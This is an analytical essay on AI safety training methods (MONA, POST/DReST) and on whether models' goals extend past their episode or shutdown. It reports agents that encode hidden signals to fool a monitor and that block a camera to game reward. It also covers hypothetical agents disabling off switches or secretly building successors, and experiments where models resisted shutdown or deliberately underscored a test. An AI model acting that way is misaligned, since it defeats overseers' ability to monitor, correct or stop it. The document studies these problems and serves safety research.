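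In the second environment, the agent summarised each loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

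The ordinary agents scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. They hid nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched only the nationality labels, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about as high as is possible without using nationality, and switching the labels did not change their scores.

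The third environment, Camera Dropbox, comes from Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015). An agent on a four-by-four grid gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can use one box to block the camera and then push both boxes in. The reward for a second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so blocking the camera always increases the agent's total reward if it has time to push both boxes in.

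Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent, which looked only one step ahead, learned to push in a single box. The MONA agent's approval came from the value function of an agent that already did the task as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to this approval, agents did the task less reliably. The researchers could often compensate by lengthening the horizon slightly, without agents learning to block the camera again. If blocking the camera took more boxes, the researchers could lengthen the horizon further.

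Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA only stops agents from discovering such tricks. They started training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA taught it the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to train an agent from scratch. This is the strongest evidence that MONA changes what training rewards as well as what the agent tries.

In another experiment, two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The agents sometimes explored this strategy but settled on competitive bidding under both methods, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

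### How much performance it costs

A MONA agent doesn't optimise its total reward, so it will usually earn less than an ordinary agent. This can be an advantage if the measured reward is wrong, as in the programming task. But MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA overseer would probably have given that move little approval.

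A MONA agent can still do more than copy its overseer. If approval equals the value of following an expert from the next state onwards, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can improve on the expert's choice at every step (Theorem C.4).

Looking further ahead doesn't always improve an agent's performance. In one small decision problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also take the first step of a harmful plan because that step happens to bring a high immediate reward. MONA removes the incentive to seek out such plans but can't guarantee that the agent never follows one.

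Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for future systems whose strategies people may not understand. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking in those. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, so they advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

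### Where the approval comes from

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on the results of the agent's plan. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and used the resulting reward as approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. Its own later decisions no longer affected the approval, but it could get more reward by influencing the frozen model.

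They describe several ways to produce approval. In the most cautious, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the job. A less restrictive method, used in the main experiments, is to estimate how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice a hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning the trick. In the least cautious, the overseer waits for the real outcome and bases approval on it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

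A commenter on the post *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback* suggests using any trusted but weaker model as the overseer. This model would both judge and use the stronger model's ideas, learning over time which ones worked. That might allow more ambitious plans, but approval would again depend partly on outcomes, so the stronger model might learn to exploit the weaker one as it exploited the frozen loan officer.

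Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing the ideal approval with approval learned from examples. For each action, two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities of intended behaviour and of hacking, and the reward was the difference between these probabilities.

| Training method | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
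| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA team released, so they aren't an independent replication. The last row is Heath's own result, from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. He ran most of his configurations only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that usually fails to push even one box into the hole has little chance to exploit the camera, so the zero in that row is weak evidence of safety. His result does suggest that useful approval may be much harder to learn than to calculate from a known solution.

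### Does approval bring the future back?

The podcast host Daniel Filan (2025) raised a related doubt when he interviewed David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Filan noted that if the overseer in the programming task rewarded only correct tests, ten trivial tests would score as well as ten thorough ones. MONA would then give the agent no reason to prefer either, so the result would depend on what the model already tended to do. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave more thorough tests higher scores despite its instructions, much as a human would find ten identical tests odd. He added that the team hadn't run a version that rewarded only correctness.

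Their exchange shows how much MONA relies on the overseer at least slightly preferring the honest strategy. Ordinary training used the same scoring model and still produced trivial tests, so this preference wasn't enough without myopic training. But the experiment doesn't show what myopic training would achieve without the preference.

Filan also presented an objection that Richard Ngo made to myopic training in 2020. To decide how much to approve of an action, an overseer has to imagine where it will lead. Suppose an AI system is writing a book and the overseer reads the first paragraph. The overseer might imagine that the finished book will sell well but not realise that it would be propaganda for AI. Approving the paragraph would then reward the start of a harmful long-term plan, even though the training counted only one step.

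Theorem 3.1 partly answers this. The overseer's expectations about the book can raise the system's reward for a paragraph, but that reward doesn't increase if the book later sells well or changes people's minds. The system therefore has no reason to hide a message in chapter 1 that will become useful in chapter 10, unless the message makes the overseer like chapter 1 more. Under ordinary training, the book's later success would reinforce hiding such a message even if nobody had noticed it.

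The reply works against plans that the overseer can't see, but in Ngo's example the overseer sees the plan's appeal and misjudges it. MONA doesn't stop the system from exploiting that mistake. *MONA three month later* stresses that approval should be based only on paths to the future that a trusted human can imagine, and that a highly accurate simulator would bring back the incentive for multi-step hacks. This restriction makes an overseer harder to exploit through unfamiliar strategies, but people can also be wrong about futures they find easy to imagine.

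### How an overseer might judge shutdown

The agent's behaviour before shutdown also depends on what the overseer approves. Suppose the widget-maker knows that its owners will switch it off at the end of day 4. That day it can make a widget by hand, service the machine to keep the machine running, or disable its own off switch. The machine makes two widgets that day in every case, so we can leave those two out of the comparison.

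| Action on day 4 | Widgets made by hand that day | Approval for all expected later widgets | The same, with no approval for disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a widget | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Service the machine | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Disable the switch | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Without any approval, the agent makes a widget and leaves the machine alone. If the overseer gives approval for every expected later widget, the agent learns to disable the switch. If the overseer gives no approval for disabling the switch, the agent services the machine instead. In each case, the agent's own objective counts only the current day.

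Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval exactly matches the value of acting optimally from the next state onwards, MONA produces an agent that is optimal for the original long-term task (Theorem C.3). If the best way to do that task includes resisting shutdown, the MONA agent will resist. The theorem shows how capable MONA could be in principle, but also that myopic training doesn't by itself make an agent accept shutdown.

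A human overseer would presumably refuse to reward an agent for openly disabling its off switch, but might not recognise milder steps as resistance. For example, the overseer might approve of a program that automatically restarts a long job after an interruption, because this is usually good practice. If the program also restarts the job after an operator deliberately stops it, the overseer has rewarded the agent for making shutdown less effective.

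### What the experiments leave untested

No agent in either study faced its own shutdown. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the outer loop overwrote poorly performing learners, but a learner couldn't observe this and could prevent it only by scoring better. Farquhar and colleagues say that correcting bad behaviour after the fact may stop working, partly because future systems might resist being turned off, but they don't test this.

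Camera Dropbox comes closest to a test of shutdown, because blocking the camera keeps the episode from ending and lets the agent go on earning reward. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera, and a MONA agent didn't. But the agent acts again in the next episode, and the simulated world stops when the episode does, so nothing happens afterward that the agent could care about or prepare for.

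In a direct test, an operator could switch the agent off partway through a task while the rest of the environment kept running. The agent would need one way to prevent the shutdown and a separate way to influence what happened afterwards. Researchers could then vary the overseer's approval for each and see whether an agent that had learned not to interfere with its switch also avoided influencing what happened after shutdown.

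## Agents trained to have no preference about when they are shut down

An objective that stops counting at shutdown still gives an agent a reason to prefer one shutdown time over another. The while-running widget-maker loses 18 widgets if its operators switch it off after day 4, because each extra day would have added to its score. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect in trained agents that collected coins in small grids. The agents earned nothing after shutdown and could delay it by moving onto a button. With ordinary training, they chose the same lifespan almost every time in a given grid.

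Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes removing this stake by training agents never to prefer one lifespan to another.

### No ranking between lifespans

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X when offered both, and it lacks a preference if it would choose at random. His condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

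- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

A trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. In Thornley's list notation, ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ means that the agent makes 5 paperclips, then 4, and is then shut down. A POST-agent that makes paperclips can prefer this trajectory to ⟨5, 3, shutdown⟩, since both have length 2. But if it has to choose between either one and ⟨5, shutdown⟩, which has length 1, it picks at random.

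Having no preference between options differs from valuing them equally. If the agent valued ⟨5, shutdown⟩ as much as each of the two longer trajectories, it would have to value those two equally, and it doesn't. It also still chooses at random between the long trajectory and the short one if we raise the 4 to 400. Thornley calls a lack of preference that survives such improvements a preferential gap, and preferences with such gaps are incomplete. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* notes that the best-known theorems about shutdown, including those of Soares and colleagues and of Turner and colleagues, all assume complete preferences.

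### Choosing between gambles

Thornley argues that choosing at random between lifespans does not mean an agent would resist shutdown half the time, because a deployed agent never chooses between fixed lifespans. It can't be certain when it will be shut down, so each of its options gives some probability to every possible lifespan. Resisting shutdown only changes how likely each lifespan is.

Thornley compares the agent to a customer who gets a free ice cream, with the flavour decided by the spin of a wheel. If the customer has no preference between the flavours, they won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. In the same way, an agent with no preference between lifespans won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley calls this condition Neutrality and proves that it follows from POST, given some further conditions that he expects competent agents to meet.

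In his example, resisting costs the paperclip-maker one paperclip but makes a late shutdown much more likely:

| Option | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance that shutdown is late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips it makes resists shutdown. An agent that is neutral about when it is shut down compares its options separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting would, whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown.

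Neutrality doesn't settle cases where one option is better for one length and worse for another. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. Investing is worse if shutdown comes first and better if it doesn't. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent works out each option's expected utility for each possible length and adds up the results:

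u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …

The sum leaves out how likely each lifespan is under the option. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. If early shutdown is unlikely, designers can scale down the utilities for short lifespans, and the agent will then plan as though early shutdown had a fixed, low probability.

A neutral+ agent therefore behaves like somebody who is certain that they can't change their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save for the future, but wouldn't spend anything on staying alive. The agent can behave this way while knowing that it could change its own chance of being shut down. It differs from an agent with utility indifference, which plans as though it won't be shut down.

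### Exceptions

The argument holds only if resisting shutdown takes resources that the agent could otherwise use to pursue its goal, such as making paperclips. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because resisting takes time and energy. In one exception, the agent blocks its only shutdown button by building a factory on top of it, because that is the most convenient site. Thornley proposes installing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

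A harder case arises when the agent would treat its survival as evidence of its own power. Suppose that if it resisted and was still running at the next step, it would conclude that it was powerful enough to make ten paperclips then. Under Neutrality+, resisting would score 0 + 10 = 10, and allowing shutdown would score 1 + 3 = 4. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost nothing into resisting and almost certainly fail. This holds only if the agent credits its survival to its own power. If it credited luck or inattentive operators instead, surviving after a feeble attempt would be little evidence of power.

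Neutral agents can also have a reason to commit in advance to resisting shutdown after good news, much as the agent in *Corrigibility* builds an arm that presses the button after bad news. In Thornley's example, a robot that would resist on the agent's behalf raises the agent's expected earnings, given a late shutdown, from $2.50 to about $3.33, because it makes late shutdowns more common when the news is good. If the robot costs $1 to build, the cost outweighs the gain and the agent doesn't build it. The protection against resistance therefore depends on such commitments costing more than the agent gains from them.

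### Does the trajectory include the aftermath?

In Thornley's examples, each trajectory ends with the word "shutdown", so the agent does not care what happens afterwards. But POST groups trajectories by when shutdown happens, which works equally well if each trajectory continues for as long as the world does. Thornley allows the agent almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length. In practice he excludes only preferences for resisting shutdown for its own sake. One of his agents prefers whichever trajectory gives its user a larger bank balance, and the user's account can still exist after the agent is shut down.

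His notation can cover a period when the agent is inactive, as his treatment of accidents shows. He defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so a robot wrecked by a car takes no further actions but isn't shut down in his sense. Its trajectory continues with a zero at each step until the signal comes. A neutral robot waits for a gap in the traffic because an accident lowers its score without changing the trajectory's length. By using zeros, he assumes that nobody else collects the trash after the robot is wrecked.

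The widget-maker shows what changes when a POST-agent's trajectories run on past shutdown. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the owners will switch it off after day 4, and otherwise it will run to day 10. On day 4 it can make a widget by hand, service the machine, or tamper with its switch, which cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 10%. Its total score depends on when it stops:

| Action on day 4 | While-running, stops after day 4 | While-running, runs to day 10 | Whole-history, stops after day 4 | Whole-history, runs to day 10 |
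|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a widget by hand | 9 | 27 | 9 | 27 |
| Service the machine | 8 | 26 | 20 | 26 |
| Tamper with the switch | 8 | 26 | 8 | 26 |

An agent that maximises its average score tampers with the switch under either objective, which gives it an average of 24.2. A neutral+ agent never tampers with it. With the while-running scores, the neutral+ agent makes a widget by hand, which is best for both lengths. With the whole-history scores, it services the machine, because 20 + 26 is more than 9 + 27. In that case it still has preferences about what happens after it stops, although POST has removed its preference about when it stops.

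The same goes for successors. Suppose the owners will certainly stop the widget-maker after day 4, and before then it can build a successor that makes two widgets a day from day 5. If it builds the successor openly, it loses one widget, and there is a 90% chance that the owners will dismantle the successor at once. If it builds the successor secretly, it loses two widgets, but the chance of dismantling falls to 10%. If the score stops at shutdown, both plans only lower it. If the score continues, the open plan adds a net 0.2 widgets on average and the secret plan adds 8.8, so the agent builds the successor in secret. The agent is shut down at the same time whatever it chooses, so POST doesn't restrain it.

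Thornley accepts the concern that an agent could create new agents that resist shutdown, but gives several reasons not to worry too much. The easiest successor to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral about its own shutdown. To make one that resisted, the agent would probably have to run a training process, and it would then have to get the new system to do what it wanted. People could also watch for attempts to do this more easily than for every possible kind of resistance. In a comment on *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that POST alone guarantees nothing about subagents, but adds that POST-agents won't give anything up to create them covertly.

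The last point holds for secrecy that protects the agent from its own early shutdown, but in the widget example secrecy protects the successor. Copying doesn't remove the problem either, because an agent can be neutral about its own shutdown and still care a great deal whether somebody switches off its copy. A designer who wants POST to cover what an agent leaves behind would have to pair it with preferences that end at shutdown, and the agent would then lose its reason to leave things in good order.

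### A reward for varying the lifespan

Thornley and several colleagues designed a reward function to train agents to satisfy POST, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same grid many times in a row. In run number i, collecting a coin of value c earns:

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could collect in the lifespan it has chosen, k is the number of lifespans available, and n is how many earlier runs had the same lifespan as this one. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

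Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer life. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers one worth 4, collecting either gives c/m = 1. The other factor shrinks each time the agent repeats a lifespan, so it does better by varying them. With λ at 0.8, two lifespans and four runs, an agent that collects everything available gets these totals:

| How the agent chooses | Total reward |
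|---|---|
| The same lifespan every time | 3.41 |
| At random, with equal chances | 4.04 on average |
| Alternating between long and short | 4.24 |

The last row shows why the agent must not remember its earlier choices. If it did, it would earn the most reward by alternating between short and long lives, and reliably choosing a short life after a long one counts as a preference between lifespans. The designers therefore make the runs look identical to the agent and give it no record of earlier ones, so the best it can do is choose at random. DReST deliberately creates the kind of link between runs that Krueger and colleagues tried to remove with context swapping.

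### Coins in a grid

Thornley and his colleagues first tried DReST on simple agents that learned by filling in a table, and so couldn't apply what they learned in one grid to another. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in grids that weren't used in training.

Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of lifespan, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each lifespan. With two lifespans, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the lifespan it has chosen.

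| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The scores of zero are the clearest evidence that ending the reward at shutdown doesn't produce neutrality. The DReST agents are well short of a perfect score, since always splitting about 79% to 21% between two lifespans would score 0.75. But POST requires only that the agent choose at random, with equal or unequal probabilities.

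The higher usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents did better in the grids they had trained on and worse in new ones. They suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely. The measure doesn't show that DReST agents collected more coins overall, because an agent that takes the coin worth 2 in a short life scores as well as one that takes the coin worth 4 in a long life.

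### Language models and the mayor's speech

The April 2026 version of the study also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of coin-collecting choices. Its neutrality rose from 0 to about 0.97. The researchers then gave it 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer. Doing so raised its expected reward but reduced oversight. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. The 47% rate is hard to interpret because a model that had learned to answer at random would score about the same.

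The July 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about everyday assignments. In one prompt, the model writes a policy memo that can score 7 or 6 in the default time, or 10 or 8 if it requests more time. A model that satisfies POST picks at random between the 7 and the 10. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run with a probability of 99.5% and Llama with 79%. After training, on new kinds of assignment, both chose it with a probability within two percentage points of 50% and almost never chose the lower-scoring option for a given length.

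They then gave the models 500 prompts of a kind absent from the training, in which the model could pay to change the odds of an early shutdown. In one, it is drafting a speech for a mayor:

| Option | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Chance that shutdown is late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 4 | 9 | 40% | 6.0 |
| Change the odds | 3 | 8 | 70% | 6.5 |

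Maximising the average favours changing the odds of shutdown, which Neutrality rules out. DReST training cut Qwen's mean probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely answer fell from 59% to about 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

Random answering can't explain this, since both models ended well below 0.5. But a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown. If Qwen made ten such choices independently, each with a 0.30 probability of influencing shutdown, it would do so at least once 97% of the time. The researchers read the probabilities directly from the models instead of collecting answers. If a model picked its answers by those probabilities, the mean of 0.30 would be a better guide to its behavior than the 1%.

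Control prompts suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when doing so would improve the score for every length, and was close to indifferent when it would not change the score for any length. This is roughly what Neutrality predicts. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown in both cases, so it may have learned a broader habit of not influencing shutdown. That habit might be safer, but it isn't what the theory describes, so Thornley's proofs are a poor guide to how far it will extend.

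### What a longer run is worth

Thorstad objects that neutrality ignores the value of running for longer. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always chooses the longer run collects 4, and one that chooses either run with equal probability averages 3. If the larger coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51, but both agents would still get the maximum usefulness score. He points out that the gap can grow without limit. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, but an agent trained to maximise this total would violate POST.

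He compares the neutral agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that they will be better off keeping the money whether or not they are jailed. The tax-dodger ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar case about paying someone to protect a car, where the reasoning fails because the owner prefers paying and keeping the windshield intact to not paying and finding it smashed. A POST-agent has no such preference for the longer life, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's consistency, but the user still gets fewer coins.

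A better reply uses Neutrality+. Thorstad's agent chooses at random because pressing the button determines how long it will live. When its lifespan is uncertain whatever it does, a neutral+ agent plans ahead instead of choosing at random, as the investment example shows. If the agent has little influence over its lifespan, it loses little by ignoring that influence.

The objection still applies wherever the agent's choices affect how long it runs. In one of Thornley's cases, an agent can earn its user $1 legally, with a 99% chance of earning another $100 later, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down before it can earn the other $100. The legal option earns $100 on average and the theft earns $3. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more both if the agent is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and if it isn't ($102 rather than $101). Thornley admits this is a drawback,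 but replies that the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it to care about the law.

Retraining comes after the theft, so it is a good remedy only for harm that people can repair. Counting what happens after shutdown would sometimes prevent the theft. If the bank always reclaimed the stolen $2 after shutdown and fined the user $5, an agent whose score ended at shutdown would still steal, but one whose score included the later balance would choose the legal option for both lengths.

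Thorstad regards the lost performance as a safety tax, and doubts that existing arguments show shutdown resistance is a serious enough problem to justify it. The loss may be small for many tasks, because people can decide how long a run should last. An operator who wants the policy memo to score 10 can grant the extra time without being asked. The loss is larger when only the agent can tell that more time would help, because DReST training makes the agent no more likely to ask for time when the benefit is large than when it is trivial.

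Cullen and colleagues haven't yet measured this loss of usefulness. The July version reports usefulness only relative to the chosen lifespan. It compares the trained language models with the originals, whereas the April version used models trained on an ordinary reward for comparison. It also doesn't establish whether POST is easier to instil reliably than good goals are. Thornley expects that it is, because POST is simple and developers can easily observe how long an agent runs. This matters because POST is meant to keep an agent from resisting shutdown when its other goals are bad.

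The prompts also stated exactly how each option would change the odds of shutdown. A deployed agent would have to notice such effects itself, for example that moving a job to another server made the job harder to stop. No option in the grids or the prompts changed anything after shutdown, so the experiments provide no evidence about how a neutral agent would treat its successors.

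## Whether language models' goals end with the task or episode

We can tell whether the widget-maker counts day 5 by reading its formula, but a trained language model has no such formula. The prompts used to test the DReST models made up for this by stating the score for each option. In ordinary use, researchers have to use a model's training and behaviour to infer what period its goals cover.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith asks whether training could produce a "schemer", a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power for AIs later. A schemer's goal has to extend beyond the training episode because the payoff comes afterwards, so Carlsmith first defines "episode".

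### How far training reaches

The intuitive episode is whatever stretch of activity developers call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about the consequences of its actions. Its length depends on which consequences can influence updates to the model. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can depend on anything that happens more than six months after an action, so the incentivized episode is at most six months long and may be far shorter.

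Developers can't assume that training pushes a model to look ahead only to the end of what they call an episode, as Krueger and colleagues showed with supposedly myopic learners. Carlsmith adds that the usual language-model architecture gives models an incentive to use their computation in ways that help with later fragments of text as well as the next one. So even if a developer calls each prediction an episode, training can still push the model to look further ahead.

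A commenter on *Scheming AIs* objects that the incentivized episode is a confused concept and that some of Carlsmith's conclusions depend on the confusion. By definition, training doesn't directly push a model to care about anything after the incentivized episode, but Carlsmith doesn't conclude from this that the model won't care. If training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, the goals "get gold coins in the next ten minutes" and "get gold coins over all time" may lead to exactly the same reward, and training could produce either.

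A goal can also extend beyond the episode but end at shutdown, because a language model usually goes on to another conversation. The model might want coins in all its future conversations but place no value on coins that others collect after its developer retires it. A goal of "gold coins over all time" extends past shutdown only if it counts coins regardless of who collects them. "Shutdown" is also ambiguous, since one running copy can stop while thousands of others continue.

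### Two routes past the episode

Carlsmith thinks the more common story is that a long-term goal arises by itself. A model might learn "get gold coins" before it knows that other episodes exist. If it never has a chance to trade coins now for coins later, training can't distinguish the long-term goal from the short-term one. Once the model understands its situation, it may work out that earning high reward now will let it avoid modification and get more coins in the long run. Carlsmith calls this strategy "training-gaming". The goal could also form later, for example if a scientific model that already understood its training came to want to learn as much about the universe as possible.

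Alternatively, training might produce a long-term goal because the goal leads to training-gaming. Suppose a model's short-term curiosity reduces its reward. If the curiosity covered the indefinite future, the model would have a reason to earn high reward now and indulge its curiosity later, so training might reinforce this change. But training makes tiny adjustments, each of which has to raise the reward, and making the curiosity slightly more far-sighted may not lead to any training-gaming. Carlsmith compares this to turning a man who wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting his brain. He doesn't rule out such a change, though, because similar intuitions about the evolution of eyes turned out to be wrong.

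The main reason to expect long-term goals is that goals have no time limit by default. If a model learns the goal of solving the maths problem in front of it, that goal doesn't expire after five minutes, even if the model gets only five minutes to work. Models may also measure time in steps or words instead of days, so a goal that ends within the episode during training may extend beyond it in other settings.

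However, training penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces the model's immediate reward. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a problem scores badly if it spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it this century. Developers can deliberately offer the model such a trade, with fewer coins now for more later, and penalise it for accepting. This works best before the model understands its training, because afterwards a model with a long-term goal might refuse the trade to hide the goal.

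The argument about missing time limits also applies to shutdown. "Get this problem solved" doesn't specify who solves it or whether the model is still running, so a model that learned this goal would have something close to a whole-history objective. But a model might instead learn the goal of giving honest answers. Carlsmith points out that such a model needn't care about any consequences of its answers, even though its goal includes no time limit.

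Longer training tasks probably make long-term goals somewhat more likely. Carlsmith notes that a month-long episode doesn't directly give a model any more reason to care about the year five trillion than a five-minute one does. But the longer episode does give the model practice in reasoning about distant consequences, which it could use in pursuing a long-term goal. Developers might also deliberately reward short-term actions that seem likely to raise a company's profit over several years. If the resulting model wanted that long-term profit, the developers might still be unable to tell whether it also cared about harm to others along the way.

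More recent work focuses on models that want reward itself. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders judges that models which want reward only within the episode are the most likely, because reinforcement learning favours them. Anders also thinks it moderately likely that models with longer-term aims will protect those aims by adapting their behaviour to training, and that developers will then select these models as they try successive versions. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current reward-seeking models probably try to please the grader for its own sake. If so, they don't care what happens after the grader has finished.

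Besides reward-seeking, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers the possibility that a model wants to be deployed. Such a model would care about events after the episode, but might not care about anything after its retirement. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, so observing training may not reveal which of these motives a model has.

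### Shutdown during an unfinished task

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models beforehand to comply with the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

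In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran a similar experiment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, so their failures include models that only hesitated.

| Instructions and situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning and an instruction to comply | 84% |
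| Clear instruction that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, plus notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

They ran each version 1,000 times. They also tried the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, which complied in every run.

The last row is evidence against a general desire to keep running, since that desire would persist after the task was finished. It is consistent with a while-running objective that scores only the maths problems, because a model with that objective can't raise its score after submitting its answers.

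Gemini's other responses give weak evidence about whether its objective counts what happens after shutdown. In the version without a warning, it sometimes tried to submit its answers early or save its results. Submitting early could serve an objective that ends at shutdown, if the answers count as soon as the model submits them. Saved results are useful only later, so saving them resembles the widget-maker servicing its machine before it stops. But models also learn from human work that saving results is good practice, and they may do it out of habit.

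### What the replacement result shows

Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the replacement notice to the clear instructions, which had already brought compliance to 100%. They wanted to see whether a greater threat would bring resistance back, and it didn't. Thorstad mistakenly describes the notice as a second change that eliminated the resistance.

This still fits concern for the task better than it fits a while-running objective. If a model counts only what it does while running, a successor's work is worth nothing to it, and deletion also removes any chance that someone will restart it. Notice of both should make the model more inclined to resist. If the model cares whether somebody solves the problems, a newer model might solve them, so the notice could make shutdown less costly, as it did for the widget-maker whose replacement made three widgets a day. (Replacing a model doesn't guarantee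 that the new one will finish the old one's problems, however.)

Obedience explains the result equally well, since the instructions said that shutdown took priority. A model that always follows clear instructions will comply whatever its other goals are and whatever happens to the task, so 100% compliance doesn't show whether those goals end at shutdown.

In *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), Gerson and Aditya found that unclear instructions explained another apparent case of self-preservation. They told models that scoring above 50% on an arithmetic test would prevent their deployment and lead to retraining that removed some of their abilities. DeepSeek R1 deliberately scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, and o3 in 32%. In its reasoning, R1 often concluded that the user wanted it to do badly. When Gerson and Aditya clarified what the user wanted, the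 rates fell to about 4% for R1 and zero for o3. Neither model seemed to give enough weight to what would happen after the test to sacrifice its score.

Readers of the DeepMind post disagreed about how reassuring such results are. One commenter argued that a model may recognise that shutdown would prevent it from finishing a task, and so still have a reason to resist, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. Another replied that developers could manage the risk of resistance if models' goals came entirely from their instructions, because the instructions could also set limits.

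Where a goal comes from is a separate question from how long it lasts. A user can ask a model to make sure a report reaches a client on Friday, and the model's goal can include that delivery even if its own run ends on Thursday.

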